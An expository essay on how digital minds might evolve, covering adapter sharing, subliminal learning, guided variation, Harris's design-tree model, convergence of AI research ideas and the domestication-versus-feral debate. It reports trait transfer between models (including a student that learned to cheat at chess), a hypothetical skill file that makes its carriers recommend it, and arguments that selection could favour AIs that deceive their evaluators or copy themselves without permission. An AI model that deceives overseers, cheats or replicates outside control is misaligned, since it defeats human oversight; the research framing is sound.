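A delay of 25 rounds reduces variety about as much with a 10% advantage as a delay of 250 rounds does with a 1% advantage. One therefore can't predict the outcome from the rate of transfer without also knowing the strength of selection, which may be why Yu and colleagues learned so little from exchange rates. The most valuable modules are also the most dangerous to variety, because the other lineages have the least time to install them. Under truncation selection, those lineages may have only a round or two.

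When everyone has the module, A's owners end up with 20% of the cluster instead of nearly all of it. They therefore have a reason to charge for the module or keep it secret. Shulman expects superorganisms to keep their innovations secret.

Counting lineages also overestimates how much variety sharing preserves. Suppose somebody improves the search module next, then the memory module, and so on until all ten have been replaced, and everyone installs each improvement immediately. There are still five lineages by ancestry, but every program now has the same ten modules. Mutation partly protects bacteria from this loss of variety by creating new differences between sweeps. Among exact copiers, variety lasts only in modules for which no single version is best for everyone, perhaps because different versions suit different jobs or work better with different neighbouring modules.

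### Adapters, skills and outputs

Digital minds can share parts in several ways, which differ mainly in what the two minds must already have in common.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a neural network behaves while leaving the original weights alone. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. A network stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. If W₀ is one of these, the adapted version is

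W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only B and A. The number r, called the rank, is small, which is where the saving comes from. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, but an adapter of rank 8 for it has only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An engineer can send such a file to anyone who runs the same base model, and they can add it or remove it without any retraining.

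The recipient needs the same base model, or a close relative, for the same reason that averaging works only on relatives. If the two networks have matrices of different sizes, the engineer can't do the addition.

Tools and skills are easier to share. A tool is a program that an AI agent can call, such as a search engine. A skill is typically a file of written instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent reads when a job requires it. Agents built on unrelated models can use the same file if they understand the instructions and can run any code. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions agents on a system called OpenClaw that pass skills to robots, which then make new abilities available to the agents. *Evolution Engineering*, from the software project Rotifer's own blog, proposes a library in which skills, which it calls genes, compete on standard tests and the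 best spread fastest to other agents. Such a library would deliberately produce gene-specific sweeps, in which each kind of skill would tend towards one version while the agents using it could remain as different as before.

The remaining channel is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) distinguishes two forms. With hard labels, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. With soft labels, it trains to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word, which contain much more information than the one word the teacher chose. Distillation can pass a skill to a network with a completely different structure, but it can also pass on traits that nobody meant to transfer.

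### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model on them. The second model became much more likely to name that animal when asked for its favourite. They called this subliminal learning. It worked when both models came from the same base model, but failed between different ones, such as from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

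They explained this mathematically. If two networks start from the same weights and the first is then changed slightly, training the second to imitate the first's outputs moves the second's weights in a similar direction, even when those outputs have nothing to do with the change. Networks with different starting weights lack this alignment, so training one on the other's outputs should not transfer the change.

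Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used small models from the Pythia family, whose developers had trained several versions with different starting weights or a different order of training data. The table shows how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than every comparable student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. It also shows the typical increase in those cases.

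| What differs between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (160 million or 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia or OLMo, another family) | 14% | 2.5 |

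A shared base is therefore not necessary, but transfer is far weaker without one. Part of the signal is in how often each number appears, because a teacher with a preference for a certain animal writes some numbers more often than it otherwise would. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that kept only these frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%.

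Results for larger models conflict on whether preferences pass between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen in both directions and found no transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a student from Meta's Llama family on the same million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Both papers show a large difference between related and unrelated students, and the second used far more data than most such experiments, which may be why it detected a weak effect. Preferences pass between families more readily when the teacher writes ordinary prose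 instead of numbers.

Skills and behaviors can also pass between models this way, not only preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in phrases and then had it answer unrelated questions. They trained a student from the same base on those answers, after removing everything about counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

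Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a reliable channel. In their experiments, it peaked at certain adapter ranks and vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter. It also depended heavily on the model's opening instructions. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none, close to its starting rate of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect does not depend entirely on adapters. The sensitivity to instructions is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that much of what passes between models might never show up in use.

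Lineages of digital minds built on the same base model can become more alike without anyone deciding they should. If five companies build on the same model and train on each other's published outputs, checking the text for unwanted content will not keep their products separate. Building on different base models separates them much better, though not completely.

### Plug-and-play parts

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels compare these channels with bacterial gene transfer. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), they argue that AI systems whose components can undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. A bacterium that picks up a resistance gene doesn't have to wait for the right mutation, because the gene has already evolved in another lineage and works on arrival. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*,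 an article in The Brighter Side of News, they think AI systems could borrow or adapt code modules in the same way. They also compare this borrowing with cancer, which takes over developmental programs already present in the body's genome.

A bacterium takes up whatever DNA is nearby. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains that a language model could instead predict which function it needs to survive and replicate, then search for code that provides it. If so, useful modules would reach the lineages that lack them much sooner, and in the five-lineage example a shorter delay preserves more lineages.

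Müller and colleagues worry mainly about speed and loss of control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they overstate how close AI is to a dangerous kind of evolution, since people still decide which systems get copied. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. An operator who watches what a program does after installing a borrowed module could miss failures for the same reason. The French-speaking student, for example, would have passed any test that included no women's names.

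Even in bacteria, many genes don't work well when they are simply moved into another cell. LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) describes gene transfer as useful but risky, because foreign genes can disrupt the cell that receives them. According to the complexity hypothesis, genes for core functions should be the hardest to transfer, since they have adapted to work with one another and the recipient already has a version that suits its own network better. A new translation skill for an AI agent resembles a resistance gene, which adds a function and affects little else. A module that controls how the agent plans and remembers is more like a core gene, and lineages are most likely to stay different in modules of this kind.

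However, core genes do turn up on plasmids and other mobile DNA. Botelho (2026), in *Acquire and rewire*, proposes that some are there because they help the mobile DNA, not its host, by making the cell behave in ways that spread that DNA.

A digital module could spread for the same reason. Suppose a skill file slows a program down, so that it leaves 5% fewer copies, but also tells the program to recommend the file to others. Each round, a tenth of the carriers recommend it to a program chosen at random, which installs the file if it lacks it. While the file is rare, the number of carriers grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045, per round. In a large population, the file eventually reaches every program and slows them all. The module is a replicator in its own right, and its fitness depends on installations as well as on how well its hosts do. Operators who test modules before installing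 them would easily stop this one, but agents that choose their own skills on each other's recommendation might not.

### Catching up, and the pull toward a common base

Transferring a module can fix a program's weakness and keep the rest of the program, whereas cloning replaces the whole program with a copy of a stronger one. For example, lineage E may be poor at translation but unusually good at spotting its own mistakes. A shared translation module lets E survive, provided E can use it, and the population keeps an ability that would otherwise have disappeared with E.

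This requirement gives every owner a reason to build on whatever base is already popular. Most published adapters will work on it, models that share it are easier to merge, and distillation between those models passes on more. An owner with a better but unusual base has to do without these or recreate them.

The pull can be strong enough to eliminate equally good bases. Suppose five bases have the same intrinsic quality, but a program's fitness is 1 plus half its base's share of the population, because more users produce more compatible modules. One base starts with 24% and the other four with 19% each. In the first round, each program on the leading base leaves 1.12 copies and each of the others leaves 1.095, a difference of just over 2%. But the advantage grows with the share. The leading base has half the population after 18 rounds and 99% after 33, when the effective number of bases has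 fallen from almost 5 to 1.02. The weight of one half is arbitrary, and a smaller one would slow the process, but the leading base would still gain share unless rare bases had some compensating advantage.

Something like this feedback exists in bacteria. Strains exchange DNA less often as they diverge genetically, which lets them diverge further. In the *Vibrio* study, Shapiro and colleagues identified 93 stretches of DNA that closely related strains had recently exchanged, and 76 of them matched another strain from the same habitat. They expect the two populations eventually to become separate clusters. However, in *Dynamics of bacterial recombination in the human gut microbiome*, Liu and Good (2024) measured recent exchange in 29 gut species and found differences in rate that neither genetic similarity nor separate habitats could easily explain.

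The *Vibrio* populations also show how more than one pool of compatible parts can last. Each population has its own habitat, so the larger pool does not displace the smaller one. AI bases that served different markets or ran on different hardware might coexist in the same way, sharing many modules within each group and few between groups. If bases compete for the same customers, the larger pool could displace the smaller one.

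Which lineages can use a module depends on its form. If owners share mostly adapters, they need a common base, and their models differ only in what they have added to it. If they share mostly skills and tools, they need only a common file format and a common way of calling programs, and the underlying models can be unrelated. Owners of a rare base can also add popular skills to it by distillation from text, but each skill requires a training run. All five lineages are therefore most likely to persist if the most valuable modules come as text or code that any model can use, and least likely if they come as weights.

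## Variation by design instead of by accident

Cloning, merging and sharing all work with parts that already exist. Someone has to write a better translation module, for example, before anyone can install it. Organisms depend on blind mutation for new variants, but digital minds can get them through directed variation, in which a person or another AI designs the change. If many designers have the same idea of what would help, a population can become uniform without selection.

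### Change without selection

The ten programs that answer customers' questions start again with five at 4 questions a minute, three at 6 and two at 8. This time each program writes exactly one successor and then retires, so every program has the same fitness. Each successor closes half of the gap between its parent's speed and a target of 10. The new programs answer 7, 8 and 9 questions a minute, and the average rises from 5.4 to 7.7. After five rounds, every program is within 0.2 of the target.

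Because fitness does not vary, the covariance term of the Price equation is zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole rise. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled this process in human societies and called it guided variation. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) explain that people use trial and error or reasoning to improve what they have learned, and others then copy the result from whoever they happen to meet. If everyone makes changes in the same direction, the population quickly converges.

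Unlike selection, guided variation does not need existing differences to work on. If all ten programs answered 6 questions a minute, guided variation would still give them successors that all answer 8. Selection among the original ten could never have produced a program that answers more than 8.

Guided variation can also make minds alike without eliminating anyone's descendants. All ten programs have a successor after five rounds, so the effective number of types by ancestry is still 10, although the successors behave almost identically. Whether minds become alike depends on whether their designers share a target. If the five slowest programs keep their successors at 4 questions a minute to give more careful answers, while the others aim for 10, the variance in speed rises from 2.44 towards 9.

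Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, compared selection with biased transformation in a simulation. Each individual had a trait value between 0 and 100, starting near 10, and newcomers replaced the whole population at every step. In the selection version, some newcomers copied the best individual, and small random errors supplied the variation. In the transformation version, newcomers copied anyone at random but tended to adjust the trait upwards. The population reached the top of the scale in both versions. Selection was faster in larger populations, where an unusually high value is more likely to appear.

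The shared direction can be bad. *Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes guided variation, in which individuals learn their way to something better, from "convergent transformation", in which people tend to change things in the same way whether or not it helps. One of Mesoudi's examples is blood-letting, which different cultures converged on as a medical treatment. AI designers could likewise share a bad habit, which every lineage might then acquire independently.

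### Harris's tree of designs

Harris's 2026 model describes AIs that design their own successors. It replaces biology's random mutations with a tree of possible programs that branches from a single root. Each program has a fixed probability of proposing each of its possible successors. No lineage returns to an earlier point in the tree, and even an exact copy counts as a new branch. Harris thinks this suits software because the number of programs that fit in a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a designer is very unlikely to repeat an old one by accident.

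People decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness. They might base it on how well the program does its job or on how much they like it. They do not control which successors a program proposes. In symbols, the amount of program n in the next round is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where the sum runs over the parents m, yₘ is the amount of parent m, fₘ is its fitness and Qₙₘ is the probability that it proposes n. A program with fitness 2 that proposes design X 70% of the time and design Y 30% of the time leaves 1.4 units of X and 0.6 of Y.

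Present fitness is a poor guide to success in this model. Suppose program A leaves three successors and program B leaves one, so A has the higher present fitness. Every later program in A's lineage leaves one successor, while those in B's lineage leave 1.5 on average. After 20 rounds, A has three living descendants and B has about 2,200.

Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent, which is the factor by which a program's descendants multiply per round in the long run. If Zₙ(s) is the number of descendants that one copy of program n has after s rounds, the exponent is the limit of

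Zₙ(s)^(1/s)

as s grows. This equals the geometric mean, over all rounds, of the average fitness of the descendants alive in each round. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5. (The limit need not exist. If a lineage alternates between fitness 1 and fitness 2, and each spell is vastly longer than all the earlier ones together, the running average never settles.)

A program's exponent can never be higher than its parent's, because its descendants are also its parent's descendants. It can be lower if a change in the program limits how fast its descendants multiply. When all the exponents exist, evolution works by eventually reducing any branch whose exponent falls below the root's to a negligible share of the population.

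In Harris's main example, the root has fitness 1, and each program is equally likely to propose a better or a worse successor. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. A lineage whose first step lowers fitness can never get above 1, while one whose first step raises it can approach 2. The, worse lineage's share of the population falls from half after one round to a quarter after two, a tenth after three and about 4% after four. The same thing then happens within the better lineage. If one program in each generation has a higher exponent than all the others, the whole population eventually descends from that program, so the population becomes uniform by ancestry even though every step creates new designs.

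### Why fitness need not rise

Fisher's theorem guarantees rising fitness only when offspring are as fit as their parents, and in Harris's model they may not be. The simplest counterexample is a tree with no branches, in which each program proposes exactly one successor and every successor is worse. Selection has no alternatives to act on, so fitness could fall from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on towards zero.

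A competent designer would presumably avoid this, but Harris notes that a less fit successor might also be a necessary step towards a much better one, in which case fitness would fall only for a while.

One safeguard is to require that every program has at least a fixed chance of proposing a successor as fit as itself. This is weaker than it sounds, because the successor may then ruin what it inherited. If the chance is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the requirement guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean of fitness won't fall below 0.2. Harris constructs a case in which the population's mean fitness meets the requirement but alternates between two values forever.

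A stronger safeguard is to require that every program have at least a fixed chance, η, of leaving a locked copy as fit as itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, the population's mean fitness converges to f*, the highest value that any lineage can reach or approach.

The proof divides the population into two parts and compares how fast they grow. For example, if η is 10% and f* is 2, we can choose a threshold just below 2, such as 1.9. The reserve is then all locked copies with fitness above 1.9.

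Locked copies only produce more locked copies, so the reserve never loses members to the rest of the population. Since fitness can get as close to 2 as we like, some lineage eventually produces a program with a fitness of, say, 1.95. That program leaves a locked copy, whose line then multiplies by 1.95 every round.

The programs outside the reserve multiply by at most 1.9 a round, so they cannot keep up with it. A program with a fitness of 1.9 or less leaves at most 1.9 successors. A program with a higher fitness can leave up to 2, but at least 10% of them are locked copies that join the reserve, so at most 1.8 remain outside.

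The reserve keeps growing relative to the rest, and its share approaches 100%. Mean fitness must then end up at 1.9 or above. The same argument works for a threshold of 1.99 or 1.999, so mean fitness converges to 2.

The upper limit on fitness is essential. Without it, a new program can be so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring far outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If most of those offspring are useless, so is most of the population, and this can happen again in every round.

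### Equal fitness and different designs

Harris's theorem is about fitness rather than design. Two locked programs that do different work could both have a fitness of exactly 2, and neither would ever displace the other.

Two programs with equal fitness can still differ greatly in number. If both start from a single copy and double every round, but one starts ten rounds earlier, the earlier one will always have 1,024 times as many copies, and the effective number of types will be about 1.002. The tie also has to be exact for both to last, since even a small difference in fitness eventually eliminates the less fit program.

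The population may never settle on one design. In another of Harris's examples, the programs along one branch have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each leaves a locked copy. Every locked line eventually loses its share of the population to a later, slightly better one. Mean fitness approaches 1 while the designs keep changing.

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its AI programs cannot communicate, merge, reuse each other's parts, or change how they design successors in response to rivals. Programs on different branches of the tree therefore cannot learn from each other. They can still propose similar designs if they happen to favour the same solutions, but whether they do is an empirical question.

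### Jumping over gaps

Foresight lets designers make changes that blind mutation almost never makes. Suppose a program's search and writing modules work well together. New versions of both would work better, but an old module and a new one cannot read each other's output. A lineage that changed one module at a time would first produce a broken program, which truncation selection would delete at once. A designer who understands the problem can replace both modules in the same release.

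Organisms can make two particular changes at once only by luck. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate in complex cells of at most one in ten billion per letter of DNA copied. If mutations at different places are independent, the chance that two particular letters change in the same copying is at most one in 10²⁰. Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to improve through large designed leaps, because engineers can partly predict what a change will do.

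Longer jumps bring more designs within reach, but they can also reduce variety, because gaps between designs keep blindly evolving lineages apart. If two populations start on different hills of a fitness landscape and can take only small uphill steps, each will climb its own hill and stay there, even if a third hill is much higher. Designers who can see the highest hill can both jump to it. Foresight therefore increases variety if there are many good designs and designers choose different ones. If one design is clearly best, or the designers all think it is, foresight lets separate lineages converge on it.

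### How similar machine proposals are

Designers that have learned from much the same text may have the same ideas without communicating. Researchers have measured this mostly in language models' answers to open-ended requests.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models requests such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for the motto of a page about wealth and self-help, two models from the same company both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform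 Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this scale because they share a topic and a format. They paired answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, which suggests that the models do repeat ideas, but less than the raw figures imply.

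Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest were quite varied, with 37 different comparisons in all, but many of the rare ones came from models that offered several metaphors at once. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river, which puts the effective number of metaphors below 1.4. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this result overstates how similar the models' answers are in general. Changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied.

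Neither team compared the models with people, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) does, for 23 models in 13 languages. The models' answers formed dense clusters, while people's answers to the same requests were spread thinly over the same range of meanings.

Research proposals more closely resemble the designs in Harris's tree. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five language models and five ways of organising the agents. They told every agent to produce something novel. The table shows the average distance in meaning between two ideas from the same area; a larger number means the ideas are less alike.

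| Ideas compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| AI ideas in general | 0.554 |
| AI ideas from different language models | 0.570 |
| AI ideas from differently organised agents | 0.572 |
| Papers by human researchers | 0.599 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. The difference was modest, but it appeared in 11 of the 12 fields, all but mathematics. Switching to another language model or another way of organising the agents recovered only part of the missing variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the least varied ideas of the five models tested, even though it was the only large commercial model and the other four were fairly small.

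The same experiment suggests that longer jumps don't necessarily bring more variety. Tang and Yang gave the agents five papers to start from and measured how far each idea moved away from them. The AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers (0.322) than later human papers citing the same work did (0.410). One system, in which several agents discuss and revise a proposal, came much closer to the human figure, at 0.382. Yet its ideas were also the most alike of any system's, with an average distance of 0.541 between them, so its agents apparently moved further from the starting papers but arrived at similar ideas.

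When agents design methods for training AI, different names can make similar methods hard to recognize. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes agents that tried to make a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They produced four methods with different names, such as SACL and ELoRA. All four combined a small adapter with a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, so counting the names would overstate how much the designs varied.

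### Giving designers different starting points

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel on the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a fully trained strong one. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, compared with 0.23 for two of the human researchers, who had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods.

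In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents kept exploring a wider range of methods, improved faster and ended with a higher score when each had a different starting direction. Without different directions, they soon concentrated on a few kinds of method, such as having the model train on its own answers. The directions were deliberately vague. For example, one agent was to use tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and another was to consider changing how much weight each piece of training data received.

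The nine agents could read each other's findings on a shared forum, so some of their convergence may have come from imitation rather than from having the same ideas. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* offers evidence that imitation doesn't explain all of it. The organisation repeated entire research runs with small teams of Claude agents, and the separate teams arrived at the same strategies. One repeat had one fewer agent, and another used a different version of Claude. These are a few case studies, and all the agents were from one company's model family.

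Instructions, too, can add only limited variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that suitable prompts made individual ideas more novel and unusual, but models from different providers still produced ideas within the same limited range, with a strong leaning towards digital technology. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that prompts increase variety, because a prompt can make one model's answers more varied while leaving them within a range that other models also cover.

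How much this similarity matters depends on how the proposals are used. Suppose every designer has an 80% chance of proposing the same favourite and a 5% chance of proposing each of four alternatives, so that the effective number of proposed designs is about 1.5. If every lineage adopts its own designer's proposal, about four fifths of the lineages will adopt the favourite in a single round. But with ten independent designers, there is an 89% chance that at least one proposes an alternative, and an operator who tests all the proposals can copy that alternative if it is better. Similar designers therefore make a population more uniform on average, but they don't necessarily deprive it of rare ideas. The greater danger is that none of the designers would ever think of a particular good design, and adding more copies of the same designer does not help with that.

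### Family trees on Hugging Face

Directed variation is already visible among published models, most of which are adaptations of someone else's model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Many are published with the name of the model they came from, and the paper uses these names to draw family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own.

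The researchers treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and intended task, as a rough equivalent of DNA. Models in the same family had more in common than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent.

Random mutation would make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. If each of two offspring changes a random tenth of its parent's features, each differs from the parent in 10% of them, but the two differ from each other in nearly 20%. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same direction. For example, if a parent supports ten languages and two developers independently adapt it for English alone, the siblings support the same language list, which differs from the parent's.

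Laufer and colleagues found this kind of drift in several traits. Later generations tended to support fewer languages and to move towards English. Their documentation was about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of it included text saying it was automatically generated. About 15% of offspring had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one. When the researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in a single order, 84% of the changes went in the same direction.

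These changes occur between parent and offspring, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Developers who never coordinated still revised their models in the same direction, much as in guided variation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market for English-language products and developers' preference for openness may explain some of the trends.

Metadata is a weak substitute for the models themselves, though. Two siblings can have the same licence, language and task but be good at very different things. Developers who publish with the same software may also end up with nearly identical descriptions. The study is good evidence that people change models in a consistent direction, but it can't establish that the networks are becoming alike.

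### Who does the selecting

A designer proposes successors, and someone or something then determines which get copied. Theorists disagree about whether people will remain in charge of this and what kind of AI will result.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because there are many systems, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some of their features. As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument, natural selection usually favours selfish and domineering creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others reciprocate. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances will apply between humans and far more capable AIs.

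Boudry and Friederich reply that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions without behaving much like wild animals. Developers borrow freely from rival systems, redesign whole systems at once and choose changes for a purpose. The comparison with blind evolution weakens as intelligent agents direct more of the process.

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. A farmer who breeds only the calmest cattle is still applying selection, but the herd becomes docile instead of aggressive. Genes for calmness are "selfish" in the biologist's sense, because they spread at the expense of other genes, but this does not make the cattle selfish. Likewise, developers could favour AIs that are obedient and harmless. They argue that even ruthless competition between companies need not change this, and compare AI with other risky technologies such as aviation and nuclear energy. A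 company competing for passengers can still choose safe aircraft designs.

However, they accept part of Hendrycks's argument. If superintelligent AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, selection would favour those best at surviving and eliminating rivals, which could be very dangerous.

Müller and colleagues distinguish two possible futures in a similar way. In their breeding scenario, people choose which AI systems reproduce, while in their ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce with heritable variation outside human control. Boudry objected in a 2026 letter in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Domesticated, not feral*, that they overstate how close the danger is, but he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat.

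In their reply that July, Müller and colleagues argued that breeding is not safe either. They pointed to the rare failures that tests can miss and to a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easy it is to control. They also think breeding could lead to the ecosystem scenario, because a deceptive AI can gain influence over the people meant to select it. To support their view that the danger may be close, they cited reports of AI systems copying themselves without permission.

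Their case for acting now rests on the precautionary principle, which the United Nations adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They compare the situation with the period before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how an animal virus could reach people, and stricter regulation could have made that less likely. This is a good argument for precautions, but it does not show that Boudry is wrong about how near the danger is. The two sides agree that a feral population would be dangerous and differ mainly on how soon it could arise and how far breeders can trust their own tests.

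Harris's model supports the concern about breeders' tests. Suppose an AI's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it, and the two evolve independently. Under the conditions of the locked-copy theorem, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable total, which requires both parts to reach their maximum. The breeders would get the most capable AI available and also the most deceptive. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment. AIs might still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests, but they would not be specifically rewarded for fooling people.

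Variety also depends on who or what does the selecting. Farmers keep both dairy and beef cattle because they want milk and meat, and a breeder of AIs could likewise maintain several lines for different purposes, even if one would win an open competition for hardware. But if all the breeders want the same qualities, domestication could produce a single breed as surely as blind selection would. In the ecosystem scenario, a slower line could not depend on anyone to maintain it, so it would survive only where its rivals could not displace it.

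## Costs of uniformity and the advantage of being rare

In most of the worked examples so far, each type had a fixed fitness, and the fittest type took over. The five competing base models were an exception because a base gained from being popular, so the leader pulled away even faster. If a type instead does worse as it becomes common, several types can last indefinitely without anyone trying to preserve them. This is called negative frequency-dependent selection. Viruses may select against common strains of bacteria in this way.

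### A stable mix of two types

Suppose a large cluster runs two types of program, A and B, and A's share of the population is p. Each A leaves 1.3 − 0.4p copies per round, and each B leaves 1.1 − 0.4(1 − p). A leaves more copies than B when the two are equally common, but a program of either type would leave 0.4 fewer copies per round if its type filled the cluster than if its type were very rare.

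| A's share | Fitness of A | Fitness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 1.10 |

A's share grows when it is below 75% and shrinks when it is above, so the population settles at three As to every B, with an effective number of types of 1.6. In general, if A's basic fitness is higher by d and the penalty for being universal is c, A's stable share is 1/2 + d/(2c). B survives only if d is smaller than c, so in this example A would take over if its lead were 0.4 or more.

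Fisher's theorem does not apply here because it assumes constant fitness. Mean fitness in this example peaks at about 1.01 when A's share is 62.5%, but selection pushes A's share to 75%, where mean fitness is 1.00.

Truncation selection can destroy the mix. If an operator starts with equal numbers of A and B and keeps only the better-scoring half, B disappears in one round because every A outscores every B. A lone B would then leave 1.1 copies, compared with 0.9 for each A, but B can return only if somebody kept the file or writes it again.

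### Attackers and the commonest design

Finding a flaw in a program takes about as much work whether ten machines run it or ten million, so attackers have reason to study widely used programs. eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* quotes the computer security specialist Daniel Geer: "It is the predators who force the prey to diversify."

The standard example is hybrid corn. Its seed comes from crossing two lines, so seed companies must stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. They used to pay people to pull off the pollen-bearing tassels. In the 1960s, many switched to plants that produce no usable pollen because of their cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. This type is called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* reports that 85 to 90% of American corn had this cytoplasm by 1970. When the companies adopted it,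 nobody knew that it also made corn vulnerable to southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that had seldom done much damage in the United States.

An epidemic needs a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and favourable weather, and all three were present in 1970. A new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread from the southeastern states in late winter to Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Bauer estimates that the blight, together with drought in some areas, cut the corn harvest by about 700 million bushels, or 15%. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the cost at $1 billion.

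AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recounts how the scientist Art Hooker warned in the spring of 1970 that breeders used many different inbred lines but essentially uniform cytoplasm. The crop was therefore not a clonal monoculture, but its effective number of cytoplasms was about 1.3, if we count all cytoplasm other than the dominant type as a single type. Unrelated digital minds that had all installed the same module would be in a similar position.

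After the blight, farmers planted somewhat more resistant seed in 1971 than anyone had expected, although Bauer gives cool, dry weather most of the credit for that year's milder outbreak. Seed companies then abandoned the Texas cytoplasm and went back to pulling tassels, so the crop did not move gradually towards a stable mix. They could do this because seed without the cytoplasm still existed. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* calls the epidemic an unlucky result of a useful technology, rather than the catastrophic mistake by breeders it is usually taken to be, and credits public research with ending it after a single year.

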